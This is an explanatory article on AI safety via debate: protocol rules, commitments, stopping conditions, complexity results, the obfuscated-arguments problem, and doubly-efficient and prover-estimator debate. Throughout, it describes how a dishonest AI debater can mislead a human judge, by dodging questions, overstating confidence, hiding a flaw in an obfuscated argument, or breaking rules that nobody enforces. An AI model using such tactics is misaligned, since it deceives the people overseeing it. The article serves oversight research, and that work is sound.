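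Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that an earlier version of their main theorem was wrong because they had defined stability with conditional probabilities. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, meaning the probability of each sub-claim taken on its own. Suppose that exactly one of 99 papers is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The marginal probability that the last paper is false is 1/99, but the conditional probability, given that the first 98 are sound, is 1.

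The paper also defends the condition itself, on the grounds that if people's judgments are imprecise, one should distrust an argument that needs many of them to be exactly right. Suppose a judge is right about each of 99 true facts with probability 0.99, independently. The judge then has only a 37% chance of accepting all 99, so will usually reject an AND over these facts even if nobody lies.

Chen and colleagues make a similar assumption for their proofs without an opponent. They call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong, so spot checks are enough for a checker. Robustness is somewhat cruder than low sensitivity because it treats all sub-claims alike. For the 99 papers with 66 in favour, equal weights give 99/17, or about 5.8, instead of 3.9, because the checker also spends effort on the 33 papers that Alice doesn't rely on.

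Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could be made robust through repetition, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This helps against careless mistakes but doesn't do much for an AND over 99 different facts. If five people judge each fact, three wrong answers about the same fact, out of 495 answers in total, can still change the result.

### When nobody can take the question apart

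So far we have assumed that a suitable tree exists. Factored cognition is the idea that people can solve difficult problems by splitting them into manageable parts, and Kovařík and Carey trace it to the research organisation Ought. In the forum post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski (2020) argues that debate might be useful even if this idea fails.

In a reply, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis. In the strong version, a person can either answer a question directly or find the right way to split it. In the weak version, there is a tree in which a person can verify every step, but the person may be unable to find it. Debate needs only the weak version, provided the debaters are capable enough to find the tree.

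Demski starts instead from "defeaters", which are explanations of why an argument is bad, and assumes that every bad argument has one, including every bad defeater. Suppose someone asks what to do with a $100 bill, and one AI suggests buying a kitten. A second AI objects that the person may have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten. The judge only has to recognise a good objection, without anyone splitting the question into parts or agreeing on a rule.

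Shah replied that this is a tree too. The best objection to *A* is *B*, but the best objection to *B* is *C*, and so on until somebody runs out of objections. The judge can check each step but has to trust that *B* and *C* are the best objections available. Shah thought this trust was justified under optimal play, because a debater with a better objection would have used it.

Demski answered with a question about what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Suppose the true answer is fish, but no evidence survives. No tree can establish this, however well the debaters play. Shah said that in that case we should want the answer to be that nobody can know, or a guess based on the typical Greek diet. That resolves the lunch example, but not cases where a correct answer has support that is far too large to show the judge, who may then reject it because the debater couldn't give them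 enough reason to believe it. Shah eventually conceded that Demski's assumption doesn't seem to imply the weak hypothesis.

Doing without trees also limits which questions a debate can settle. Demski's judge assesses each claim on its merits, which works if the claim has a short justification. For example, the judge can check that a delivery route is under 100 km by adding up the distances. With a tree, the judge can also rely on claims about parts that nobody examined, because the opponent could have challenged them and didn't. This lets a short debate settle questions whose full justification is very long. To settle some of these questions without a tree, Demski suggests training debaters first and then letting the judge consult them in later debates.

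Another exchange was about whether a debater has to respond to the opponent's tree. Demski imagines a debate about 2 + 2. The honest debater splits it into 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. The opponent doesn't dispute any of these but says the answer is 5, because 2 + 3 is 6 and 2 + 2 must be one less. If the honest debater attacks 2 + 3 = 6, the opponent can derive it from 2 + 4 = 7, and so on forever.

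Shah's argument that honesty wins depends on the opponent choosing one of the honest debater's sub-claims to dispute. If the tree is finite, the debaters eventually reach something the judge can check. Shah agreed that the rules have to make the opponent choose a sub-claim, and suggested exploring both sides' arguments in parallel if necessary, which would double the work. He noted that a debate of limited length needs a shallow enough tree, and that such a tree presumably doesn't exist for every question.

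Shah pointed out that defeaters only work if at least some good arguments have no convincing objection, since otherwise nothing in the game distinguishes good arguments from bad ones. Demski was reluctant to assume even this, and preferred to assume that misleading objections exist but are harder to find. The case for honesty then depends on what the debaters discover during training rather than on optimal play. Another commenter objected that the judge must also see that the flaw a debater describes applies to the argument. A judge who doesn't know the digit-sum test has as much difficulty with a valid objection as with a valid split.

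## The protocol: which arguments are legal, in what order, and when debate stops

Shah's case for honesty needed a rule that makes a debater dispute one of the opponent's sub-claims instead of changing the subject. Such rules make up the protocol, which Kovařík and Carey define as a function *P*. It takes the dialogue so far (the question *q*, the answers *a*₁ and *a*₂, and all the arguments made) and returns the set of arguments that are legal next.

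Three other choices go with this function:

- The communication language contains everything a debater could ever say. It might be English, or only strings of 0s and 1s.
- The turn order is normally alternating, so that one debater makes arguments 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the other makes arguments 2, 4, 6.
- The stopping condition is the set of dialogues that count as finished.

### The simplest protocol

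In feature debate, debaters only reveal the true values of facts, so an argument is just the number of a fact. The language is {1, 2, 3, ...}. If the debaters have revealed facts *i*₁, ..., *i*_k so far, the legal arguments are all the others:

*P*(*q*, *a*₁, *a*₂, *i*₁, ..., *i*_k) = {1, 2, 3, ...} \ {*i*₁, ..., *i*_k}

A random draw decides who speaks first, and the debate stops when each side has made *N* arguments.

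Suppose *N* is 2 and the question is whether most of the five things about the Bali trip will go as planned. Only fact 5, the dry weather, is false. Alice answers yes and Bob answers no. The judge starts out thinking each fact is equally likely to be true or false.

| Turn | Speaker | Legal facts | Reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob | all | 5: the weather won't be dry |
| 2 | Alice | all but 5 | 1: the passport will arrive in time |
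| 3 | Bob | all but 1 and 5 | 6: the hotel lobby has a piano |
| 4 | Alice | all but 1, 5 and 6 | 2: the plane has a seat left |

The judge now knows two true facts and one false one. Alice's answer is wrong only if the two remaining facts are both false, so the judge gives it a 75% probability of being right. If only facts 1 to 5 were legal, Bob would have to reveal a true fact on turn 3. After Alice's reply, the judge would know three true facts and be certain she was right.

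The rule against repetition achieves little here, because a debater with nothing useful to say can always reveal an irrelevant fact instead of repeating one.

### Rules for a program and rules for the judge

A program can compare strings and count turns, but it can't easily tell whether an argument is relevant to the question. Many of the rules designers want have two versions, one that a program can enforce and a more useful one that needs the judge.

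| A program can enforce | The judge has to enforce |
|---|---|
| Don't repeat a sentence word for word | Don't rephrase an earlier point |
| Stop after *N* rounds | Stop when nobody has anything relevant left to say |
| Use at most 100 words per turn | Keep to one coherent line of argument |
| Make exactly one rebuttal | Don't bring new evidence into the rebuttal |

Two experiments from 2026 used rules of both types. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each debater three turns of up to 100 words. They also required every argument to fit a general position, so a debater who defended a false statement about US policy on supersonic aircraft had to argue throughout as if such aircraft had never existed. The researchers expected that, without this rule, models trained to be truthful would gradually come to argue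 the same position in different words.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) used six-turn debates about detective stories. The debaters first presented facts that favoured their side without interpreting them, then explained how the evidence supported their accusation, and finally attacked the other side's accusation. They could interpret the story freely but could not invent facts or bring in outside evidence, and their rebuttals could use only evidence already presented in the debate.

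In both experiments, these rules were instructions to the debaters. Instructions may be enough for a model that isn't being trained to win. But a debater that is rewarded for winning during training will probably learn to break any rule that neither a program nor the judge enforces.

Courts also leave some rules to judgment. *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* cites Rule 403, which lets a US court exclude relevant evidence if the danger of misleading the jury or wasting time on repetition substantially outweighs the evidence's value. A trial judge can often keep such evidence from the jury, but in AI debate the same person usually enforces the rules and picks the winner, so an illegal argument may already have influenced them by the time they notice it is illegal.

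### Who speaks when

Kenton and colleagues compared protocols that differ in the number of players and turns. In the shortest, Alice has no opponent, and the judge scores her solution. In the next, Bob criticises the solution before the judge decides, and in the longest, Alice also gets a rebuttal. Each debater can reason before speaking, and neither the opponent nor the judge sees this reasoning.

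Debaters can also speak simultaneously. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, both debaters wrote their arguments for each round having seen only the earlier rounds, because previous work suggested that judges might favour whoever speaks second. The researchers also swapped the order of the arguments on the page, which turned 100 pairs of statements into 200 debates. One drawback is that neither debater can respond to what the other says in the last round.

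Competitive debating handles this problem with a rule that judges ignore new topics in the final speech, as *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* explains. The ban on new evidence in rebuttals has a similar effect.

### Commitments and the single pixel

Real debates need a richer language than one in which debaters only cite facts by number. Irving and colleagues built a website where people could try one. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. The debaters talk in ordinary language and can draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each debater may reveal one pixel during the debate and can't lie about that pixel.

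The earlier exchange about the cat's green eye comes from this game. Kovařík and Carey use a similar exchange to explain commitments, which are claims a debater has made and must now stand by. In the expanded version of their exchange below, Alice says the animal is a cat and Bob says it is a dog.

1. Bob says that the brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear.
2. Alice says that it is the collar of an otherwise white cat. Both debaters are now committed to the patch being brown, so the judge can take that as settled. Alice is also committed to the fur being white.
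3. Bob draws a small rectangle above the patch and says that the brown ear continues there.
4. Alice says that the pixel at the centre of the rectangle is white.
5. If Bob agrees, he contradicts what he said in step 3. If he says that the pixel is brown, Alice reveals it and wins.

Bob might also ignore the pixel and talk about the animal's tail. The judge can then treat Alice's claim as conceded and conclude that the pixel is white, even though she hasn't proved it. Bob can see the photograph and is still allowed to reveal a pixel, so if Alice were lying, he could reveal this one and win immediately. If she is telling the truth, revealing it would only confirm her claim.

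So Alice can describe hundreds of pixels without revealing any of them. Irving and colleagues conclude that the one-pixel limit isn't serious, and that the important factors are the length of the debate and whether the judge understands it. In informal games, they found it extremely difficult to lie to a judge when the players knew how to play.

Bob's silence is evidence for Alice's claim only if he could have exposed a lie, though. He can't expose one if he has already used his pixel to support a claim of his own, or if Alice describes the pixel in the last argument of the debate, which leaves him no turn to respond.

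Kovařík and Carey expect commitments to favour honesty, because a debater who describes the world as it is should find it easier to stay consistent. The protocol then needs "effect rules", which define how each argument changes the debaters' commitments. Some formal systems of dialogue let speakers retract a claim. If Bob could change his claim from an ear to a paw after step 4, Alice would have to start again, just as she would if he could change his answer.

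### One refutation is enough

Irving and colleagues want a rule for AI debate that requires a debater to show a flaw in only one of the opponent's points, however many the opponent made. This is the opposite of competitive debating, where judges penalise a team that leaves any of its opponents' arguments unanswered.

Short debates depend on the rule that debaters reply only to the most doubtful point in each argument. Suppose every argument consists of three points. If debaters had to answer each point with a separate argument, four levels of argument would contain 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 points. If they answer only the most doubtful point each time, there are 12. The rule also gives debaters a reason to leave out points they can't defend.

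Judges may find this unnatural. Irving and colleagues imagine that Bob makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one is misleading. The judge may still want to side with Bob because of the convincing point, so the instructions may have to state the rule explicitly.

The rule can give the wrong result when many weak pieces of evidence add up to a strong case. Suppose Alice says that a hotel is good because ten guests independently praised it, and genuine praise is twice as likely for a good hotel as for a bad one. Starting from even odds, ten genuine reviews give odds of 1,024 to 1 that the hotel is good. If Bob shows that one review is fake and the other nine are genuine, the odds are still 512 to 1, but Alice loses under the rule. If each review has a 10% chance of being fake, an honest Alice would lose this way about 65% of the time, because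 at least one of the ten would be fake.

Irving and colleagues propose requiring debaters to state how confident they are in each point. If Alice says that each review is 90% likely to be genuine, a single fake doesn't refute her. Bob has to show that 90% was too high. Irving and colleagues warn that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, so the approach needs experiments.

Letting debaters state their confidence gives them a new way to cheat, which is to overstate it. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) gives the example of a claim that is 98% likely to be true. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time.

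The protocol therefore uses a proper scoring rule, under which debaters get the best average score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe. With a logarithmic score, for instance, the dishonest debater scores 0.02 points more than the honest one if the claim is true and 5.3 points less if it is false, which averages to a loss of about 0.09.

Separate probabilities can also mislead the judge. Suppose Bob makes two claims, and Alice knows that exactly one is false but not which. If she gives each a 50% chance of being true, the judge may think there is a 25% chance that both are true. Barnes and Christiano let her say instead that the second claim has a 0% chance of being true if the first is true.

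### The rules that came out of debates between people

Barnes and colleagues started in 2019 with few rules. Their debaters took turns writing up to 350 characters of free text, and the researchers planned to show the transcripts to many online workers. They dropped this plan partly because the workers rushed. But the results were still unreliable when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate and could question the debaters. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

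The dishonest debaters were good at avoiding the weak parts of their arguments. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had uneven density. The dishonest side pretended not to understand and asked a new question. The judge then had to keep track of which questions were still unanswered.

The team added rules to stop particular evasions, and Barnes and Christiano extended the list in 2020.

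| Evasion | Rule |
|---|---|
| Dodging questions and steering the debate elsewhere | Debaters state separate claims, and the next round is about one disputed claim |
| Imposing a misleading way of looking at the problem | Both sides present their arguments simultaneously, and both can attack |
| Saying only true things that suggest a false conclusion | Debaters can dispute whether the claims in a round support the answer |
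| Exploiting vague ideas of what counts as "true" | Debaters argue about which of two answers to a question is better |
| Changing the meaning of a word | Debaters can cross-examine an earlier copy of their opponent |
| Returning to the same question forever | Debaters pay to continue |

In the 2019 version, each side writes an argument of two to four claims. The argument and the claim it supports must fit within 250 characters. Each side then has another 250 characters for objections. The opponent can concede an objection, which then becomes part of the argument, or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round. The researchers let the dishonest side choose which one, to avoid making the test too easy.

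Cross-examination, the most unusual of these rules, addresses ambiguous claims. The debater who said that the iceberg's "displacement" increases could later claim to have meant either the ice alone or the ice and air together. Cross-examination lets the opponent ask a copy of that debater, from the moment it made the claim, a question of up to 200 characters. The copy doesn't know which step the opponent will attack, so it can't choose the meaning that helps its case.

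If the copy says "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the step from that answer to the water spilling over. If it says "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If the copy refuses to answer, the opponent can quote the refusal to show the judge that it is being evasive. Inconsistent answers are risky too, because the opponent can ask about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes. The judge only spends time reading the quoted exchange.

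Unlike an AI model, a human debater can't easily be copied. One substitute is to let a debater whose opponent gives an unexpected answer return to the earlier round and replay the debate from there. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back.

Another substitute uses teams of two. Bob's partner sees the debate only up to the original claim and answers the same question as Bob. Alice's partner then guesses which answer came from Bob's partner, and Alice's team wins if the guess is right. A commenter on the write-up pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a dishonest team should demand this test as soon as its chance of winning falls below 50%.

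Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, but they worried about training with it because a debater has to agree with its own copies while staying unpredictable to its opponent, which is another copy. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, where teammates can't coordinate in secret and lose if they make different choices. They suspected that such a game has no equilibrium. None of these rules solved the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano described in the post that contains the extended list.

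### When to stop

A fixed number of rounds is easy to enforce but lets a debater stall. Kovařík and Carey construct questions in which some facts come in pairs, an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely solution. In a debate about a trip, for example, Bob reveals that the airline's pilots are on strike. The judge gives up on the trip until Alice reveals that another airline will honour the tickets. Her reply uses up one of her arguments and only returns the judge to their earlier opinion. If Bob speaks first and has one such problem for every round, Alice never gets to make her own case. The debaters could hold a separate debate about whether Bob is arguing fairly, but Kovařík and Carey note that this may be even harder to judge.

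Without a fixed limit, a debate might never end. Suppose one debater is chosen at random after each round to pick the next question. A dishonest debater can then pick the same question every time it is chosen, and the debate may never reach anything the judge can check. In Barnes and Christiano's solution, a debater has to give up a small part of its score to pick the next question. If neither debater is willing to do so, the debate ends. If only one is willing, that debater picks, and if both are, one of them is chosen at random.

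A debate can also end at the first objection. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) studies a protocol in which Alice makes a claim about how likely a randomised computation is to output 1. At each step she states a probability for the next bit. Bob can accept it, and the computation continues with a randomly drawn bit, or he can abort. After an abort, the judge checks only that probability, and whoever was right about it wins. If Bob never aborts, Alice wins. (The paper calls Bob a cross-examiner, although he doesn't ask questions.)

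Under Barnes and colleagues' rules, a debate ends when it reaches a maximum number of rounds or when no challenged objections remain. In the second case, they told the judge to assume that each conceded objection was probably valid, though they were fairly sure this assumption was wrong. Suppose an honest debater has an 80% chance of winning a dispute over an objection, but an 85% chance of winning the debate if it concedes. It will concede, even though the objection probably wouldn't have survived a challenge. Bob's silence about the pixel was easier to interpret because revealing the pixel would have settled the matter with certainty.

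## Protocols that follow one disputed sub-claim

Several rules in the last section narrow a debate from one disputed claim to a smaller one until it reaches something the judge can check. The judge then sees a single path through a tree that may contain millions of claims.

### Why one path can be enough

Suppose Alice makes a false claim and supports it with sub-claims that would together make it true. At least one of those sub-claims must be false. If Bob disputes a false one, Alice has to support it with further sub-claims, and at least one of these must also be false. If Bob keeps disputing false sub-claims, the debate ends at a false statement that is simple enough for the judge to check. This process doesn't put an honest Alice at a disadvantage, because if her claim and all her sub-claims are true, every path ends in a true statement.

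So if both debaters play well, the statement at the end of the path is true exactly when the claim at the top is true. The judge never sees the other branches, but Bob could have chosen any of them.

Debaters can also turn a long chain of reasoning into a shallow tree. Irving and colleagues suggest that Alice state the conclusion of the first half, and that the debaters then examine only one of the two halves. Repeating this ten times is enough to isolate a single step in a chain of 1,000.

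### From P to PSPACE

To find out how hard a question a debate could settle in theory, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that must run in polynomial time. Its number of steps can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The more statements they may make, the harder the questions a debate can settle.

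| Statements allowed | Questions the judge can settle | Complexity class | Comparable training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | those the judge can answer alone | P | learning from correct examples |
| 1 | those where the judge can check a solution that Alice has found | NP | reinforcement learning |
| 2 | those where Alice's solution has to survive every objection Bob could make | Σ₂P | games with two moves |
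| a fixed number *n* | the same, with *n* alternating statements | Σ_nP | games with *n* moves |
| up to a fixed power of the question's length | those a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took | PSPACE | games of variable length |

A large sudoku is an example for the second row, because finding the solution is hard but checking it is easy. The vacation question belongs in the third row if the judge can rank any two destinations, since Alice's choice has to beat every place Bob could name. PSPACE contains much harder problems, such as whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of turns. (Most researchers believe that P, NP and PSPACE really are different, but nobody has proved it.)

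Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The short proof relies on a textbook result that every such problem can be rewritten in the form "there is a first move for Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a second move for Alice such that ...", ending with a quick check of all the moves. This describes a game that Alice can win exactly when the answer is yes. The debaters play this game, and the judge does the check.

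Irving, Christiano and Amodei present the theorem as an analogy, since they don't expect any practical AI system to solve all of PSPACE. They take it to suggest that a weak judge needn't limit what debate can achieve. *Debate is efficient with your time* shows that the judge doesn't even have to read most of the debate, again assuming debaters with unlimited computing power.

### Counting the primes up to 16

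Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to some limit. Suppose the limit is 16 and Alice says there are 7, when the true count is 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). In each round she has to give a count for each half of the disputed range, and Bob picks the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

| Round | Disputed range | Alice's count | Her counts for the halves | Bob picks |
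|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 3 | 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 4 | 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 isn't | 15 |

The judge now checks one number, 15. It is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. The judge's only other task is to check that Alice's two counts add up in each round. Wherever Alice had put the extra prime, Bob would have followed it. If she had said 6 and counted correctly throughout, he would have had no false half to pick.

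Each doubling of the limit adds only one round, so a debate about the primes up to a billion takes about 30 rounds. The judge's work hardly grows, but Bob has to know the true count in each half. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes a number of steps that grows roughly with the square root of the limit, or about 10¹⁰⁰ steps for a limit with 200 digits. This doesn't affect the theorem, which is about debaters with unlimited computing power. A Bob who can't count the primes has to guess. If Alice puts her lie in only one half each round, his chance of finding it is 1/16 when the limit is 16 and about one in a billion when the limit is a billion.

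### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Counting the primes up to a huge number is hard for both Alice and Bob. In the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020, both debaters know the right answer to the original question, but Bob still can't refute Alice's lie.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain it with factoring. Suppose *x* is the product of two prime numbers of about 300 digits each. Both debaters can use a fast calculation called the Miller–Rabin test to learn that *x* isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. (The RSA encryption system relies on this.) Alice claims that *x* is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these sub-claims is false, but he can't tell which. When he picks one, Alice divides that range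 into ten again. He would need to guess right about 300 times in a row to reach a factor.

Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either. She only had to divide up some numbers, which takes almost no computation, while Bob would have to break the encryption to refute her. The 2018 theorem therefore doesn't hold for debaters of limited power. A false claim still needs a false sub-claim, but Bob may not be able to find it.

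Bob could tell the judge that the argument has a flaw but that he doesn't know where. But a dishonest Bob could say the same about any long, correct argument. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes stresses that this was always the difficulty. A judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then ignore many honest ones too.

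The problem also arises outside cryptography. In Barnes and Christiano's human debates about physics, the honest side could be confident of the answer but unable to say which step of the other side's argument was wrong.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) require Alice to write everything down so that Bob can always find the flaw. Their simplest protocol starts from instructions for answering the question, some of which may call for human judgement.

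1. Alice carries out the instructions and records every step.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge looks at that step and at the earlier entries it depends on, and decides whether it is right.

An honest Alice needs to carry out the instructions only once. An honest Bob can carry them out too and compare the results, so he needs about as much computation as she does. Either can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the record is. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the work is manageable for both the honest debater and the judge.

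(A second version doesn't need a full record. Alice states what the computation looks like halfway through, Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong, and they continue as in the prime-counting debate. Here Bob can always tell which half is wrong by running it himself. But the judge has to read a complete snapshot of the computer's memory in each round, which can be a lot.)

The factoring trick no longer works. To show that *x* has no factors, Alice would have to record a failed division for every possible factor, and she would never finish. An honest Alice can easily record a run of the Miller–Rabin test.

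This approach works only if there is a complete argument that is short enough for the debaters to write out and that people could in principle check from beginning to end. If Alice has written a large program, she has to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. The 2018 proposal was meant to handle arguments far too large to write out in full.

People don't always give the same judgement twice, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues have another protocol for judgements that are partly random. It extends the earlier protocol in which Bob can abort. Suppose the question is whether caffeine helps students learn, and the instructions are to collect the existing studies and exclude those with clear flaws. For each study, Alice states the probability that a person would see a clear flaw in it, say 3/4. A random draw with that probability determines whether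 the study is excluded, and Alice goes on to the next step. If Bob thinks 3/4 is wrong, he stops the process and human raters assess that study. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 3/4.

To make the draw fair, a copy of Alice and a copy of Bob each choose a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's choice. If they choose 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3, and dropping the whole-number part leaves 0.3. This is below 0.75, so the study is excluded. As long as one of the two copies chooses at random, the other can't influence the result.

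When judgements are random, small errors can add up. If Alice's probabilities are all slightly wrong in the same direction, Bob may have no single step worth disputing even though the final answer is badly off. The guarantee therefore depends on *K*, the maximum number of percentage points by which the final answer's probability can change when no judgement's probability changes by more than one point. The number of human judgements grows with *K*², so the protocol saves work only if *K*² is well below the number of steps. If a plan fails whenever any one of 100 judgements goes wrong, *K* can be close to 100 and *K*² close to 10,000.

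In these theorems, a "constant" number of judgements is one that doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be large. With *K* = 1 and the constants in the written proof, raters would have to judge the disputed step about 20 million times. Nobody would run the protocol that way, and the computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

### Prover-estimator debate

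Prover-estimator debate goes back to exploring only one path of a large tree. Bob no longer has to say which sub-claim is false. He only has to say how likely each one is to be true, and Alice has to find a mistake in his probabilities. The protocol dates from 2025, and these are the moves in the corrected version of July 2026, slightly simplified:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true.
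2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She also splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how they depend on each other. Together with the combination rule, these imply a new probability for the claim.
4. If the new probability differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
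5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. At the bottom of the tree the judge gives the true answer, which takes the place of Bob's new probability.

Alice also gets a small reward at the start if Bob's first probability agrees with her answer. The stakes then increase by a factor of ρ at each level, where ρ is the limit on how sensitive an argument may be.

Consider the factoring trick again, but with only one level, so that the judge can check each of the ten ranges directly. Suppose exactly one contains a factor and nobody knows which. Bob says that the probability that *x* is prime is 0, so Alice gets no starting reward for claiming that it is. For each range, he says that the claim "there is no factor here" is 90% likely to be true, and that exactly one of the ten claims is false. His probabilities fit together, so Alice gains nothing in step 4. She then picks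 a range and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1, but the tenth time she loses 0.9, so her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

She also scores 0 on average if she says that 90% is too high. Bob has beaten the obfuscated argument by admitting what he doesn't know.

If Alice could tell where the factor was, she would pick that range, say 90% was too high, and gain 0.9. So the protocol requires Bob to know whatever Alice knows. In a reply under the 2025 post, Irving says this should hold if the two are similar models and Bob can see Alice's reasoning or context, but not if Alice is a much stronger model.

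Now suppose Alice is honest and Bob isn't. She says that a majority of 99 papers support a claim, and 66 of them really do. The limit ρ is 4 and there is again one level, so the starting reward is 1/16, or about 0.06. Bob says that the claim is certainly false. To be consistent, he has to believe that at least 17 of the 66 papers don't support it in every case he considers possible, so he must give at least one of them a probability of 74% or less. Alice picks that paper and says his probability is too low. The judge confirms that the paper supports the claim, and she gains at least 0.26. Bob would have done better to be honest, because she would then have gained only 0.06.

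This fails if Alice's argument needs all 99 papers to be right. Bob can say that exactly one is wrong and give each a 98/99 probability of being right. When the judge confirms the paper Alice has picked, she gains only 0.01, so Bob does better by lying and a correct argument loses. Alice therefore needs a stable argument, as defined in the earlier section on combination rules. Brown-Cohen and colleagues emphasise that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because an honest Bob can still keep a lying Alice's reward low if her argument is unstable.

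The guarantee assumes that, on almost all questions, Alice has a stable argument and can correctly answer every sub-claim that might come up in it. If she is honest, her expected reward on those questions is at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the number of levels, whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to at most 1/ρ^(*d*+1) times the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, the guaranteed reward for honesty is 1/256. If Alice lies on a tenth of the questions, she loses at least a tenth of this, or about 0.0004, minus the error, so training has to be sensitive to a difference of that size.

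Another drawback is that the proof's bound on Bob's computation grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims per split, because he has to consider every combination of true and false sub-claims. This factor is about a billion for 10 sub-claims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99, so the guarantee is of no practical use for a split into 99 papers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat *q* as a small fixed number.

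The proof also doesn't provide a way to train Bob. It constructs him by starting with equal probabilities for everything and correcting them whenever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has, so the proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but ordinary training would have to find him. Guan and Hou (2026) tried this with small language models in *When Debate Fails*, and the models didn't learn to play honestly.

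Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and Irving agreed. The protocol doesn't solve the examples Barnes originally used to describe the problem. A proof in which every step has to be right is too unstable for the protocol, even if the debaters understand the proof perfectly.

Barnes sees two reasons for hope. Obfuscation may be rare in practice, for example because whatever the debaters know usually has a short, stable argument. Or someone may find a protocol that reveals whether the debaters would recognise a flawed branch if there were one. For example, a mathematician can often see quickly whether a proposed lemma is wrong, but nobody can quickly see whether a given range contains a factor of a large number.

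Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

### Too sensitive, or pick one at random

In 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob only has to understand how Alice's argument fits together, and doesn't need to estimate how likely any claim is to be true.

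1. Alice answers the question, splits her claim into sub-claims, and says whether each is true or false. She loses immediately if the combination rule doesn't turn these answers into her answer to the claim.
2. Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity of the split, the measure of how well a lie can hide among the sub-claims. If it is above the limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one sub-claim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to it by splitting it in the same way.
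4. After *d* levels, the judge checks the one remaining claim.

In step 3, Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight *t*(*i*), as in the earlier game of hide-and-seek.

Suppose the limit is 4 and Alice tries the factoring trick. She needs all ten ranges to be free of factors, so the sensitivity is 10 and she loses at once. Dividing the numbers into halves would lower the sensitivity to 2, but she would then need about 1,000 levels to get down to single numbers. A three-level debate would end with a range still much too large for the judge to check, so this isn't a valid decomposition.

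An honest Alice always wins if she has a decomposition that stays within the limit and can answer all its sub-claims. A dishonest Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, whatever she does. The proof works by tracing her lie down the tree of sub-claims.

- Suppose that Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, and that her split passes both tests. Let *B* be the set of sub-claims that she has answered wrongly.
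- *B* can't be empty. If all her answers to the sub-claims were right, the rule would turn them into the right answer to the claim.
- *B* is a sensitive block. If we corrected every answer in *B*, all the answers would be right, and the result would change from Alice's wrong answer to the right one.
- By the definition of the weights, those in any sensitive block add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to the sensitivity, which is at most ρ. So Bob picks a sub-claim in *B* with probability at least 1/ρ.
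- If he does, Alice has to defend another wrong answer at the next level, and the same reasoning applies. The probability that this happens at all *d* levels is at least (1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × ... × (1/ρ) = 1/ρ^*d*. The judge then finds that her last answer is wrong.

If Alice fails one of the tests on the way, she loses even sooner, so the bound still holds.

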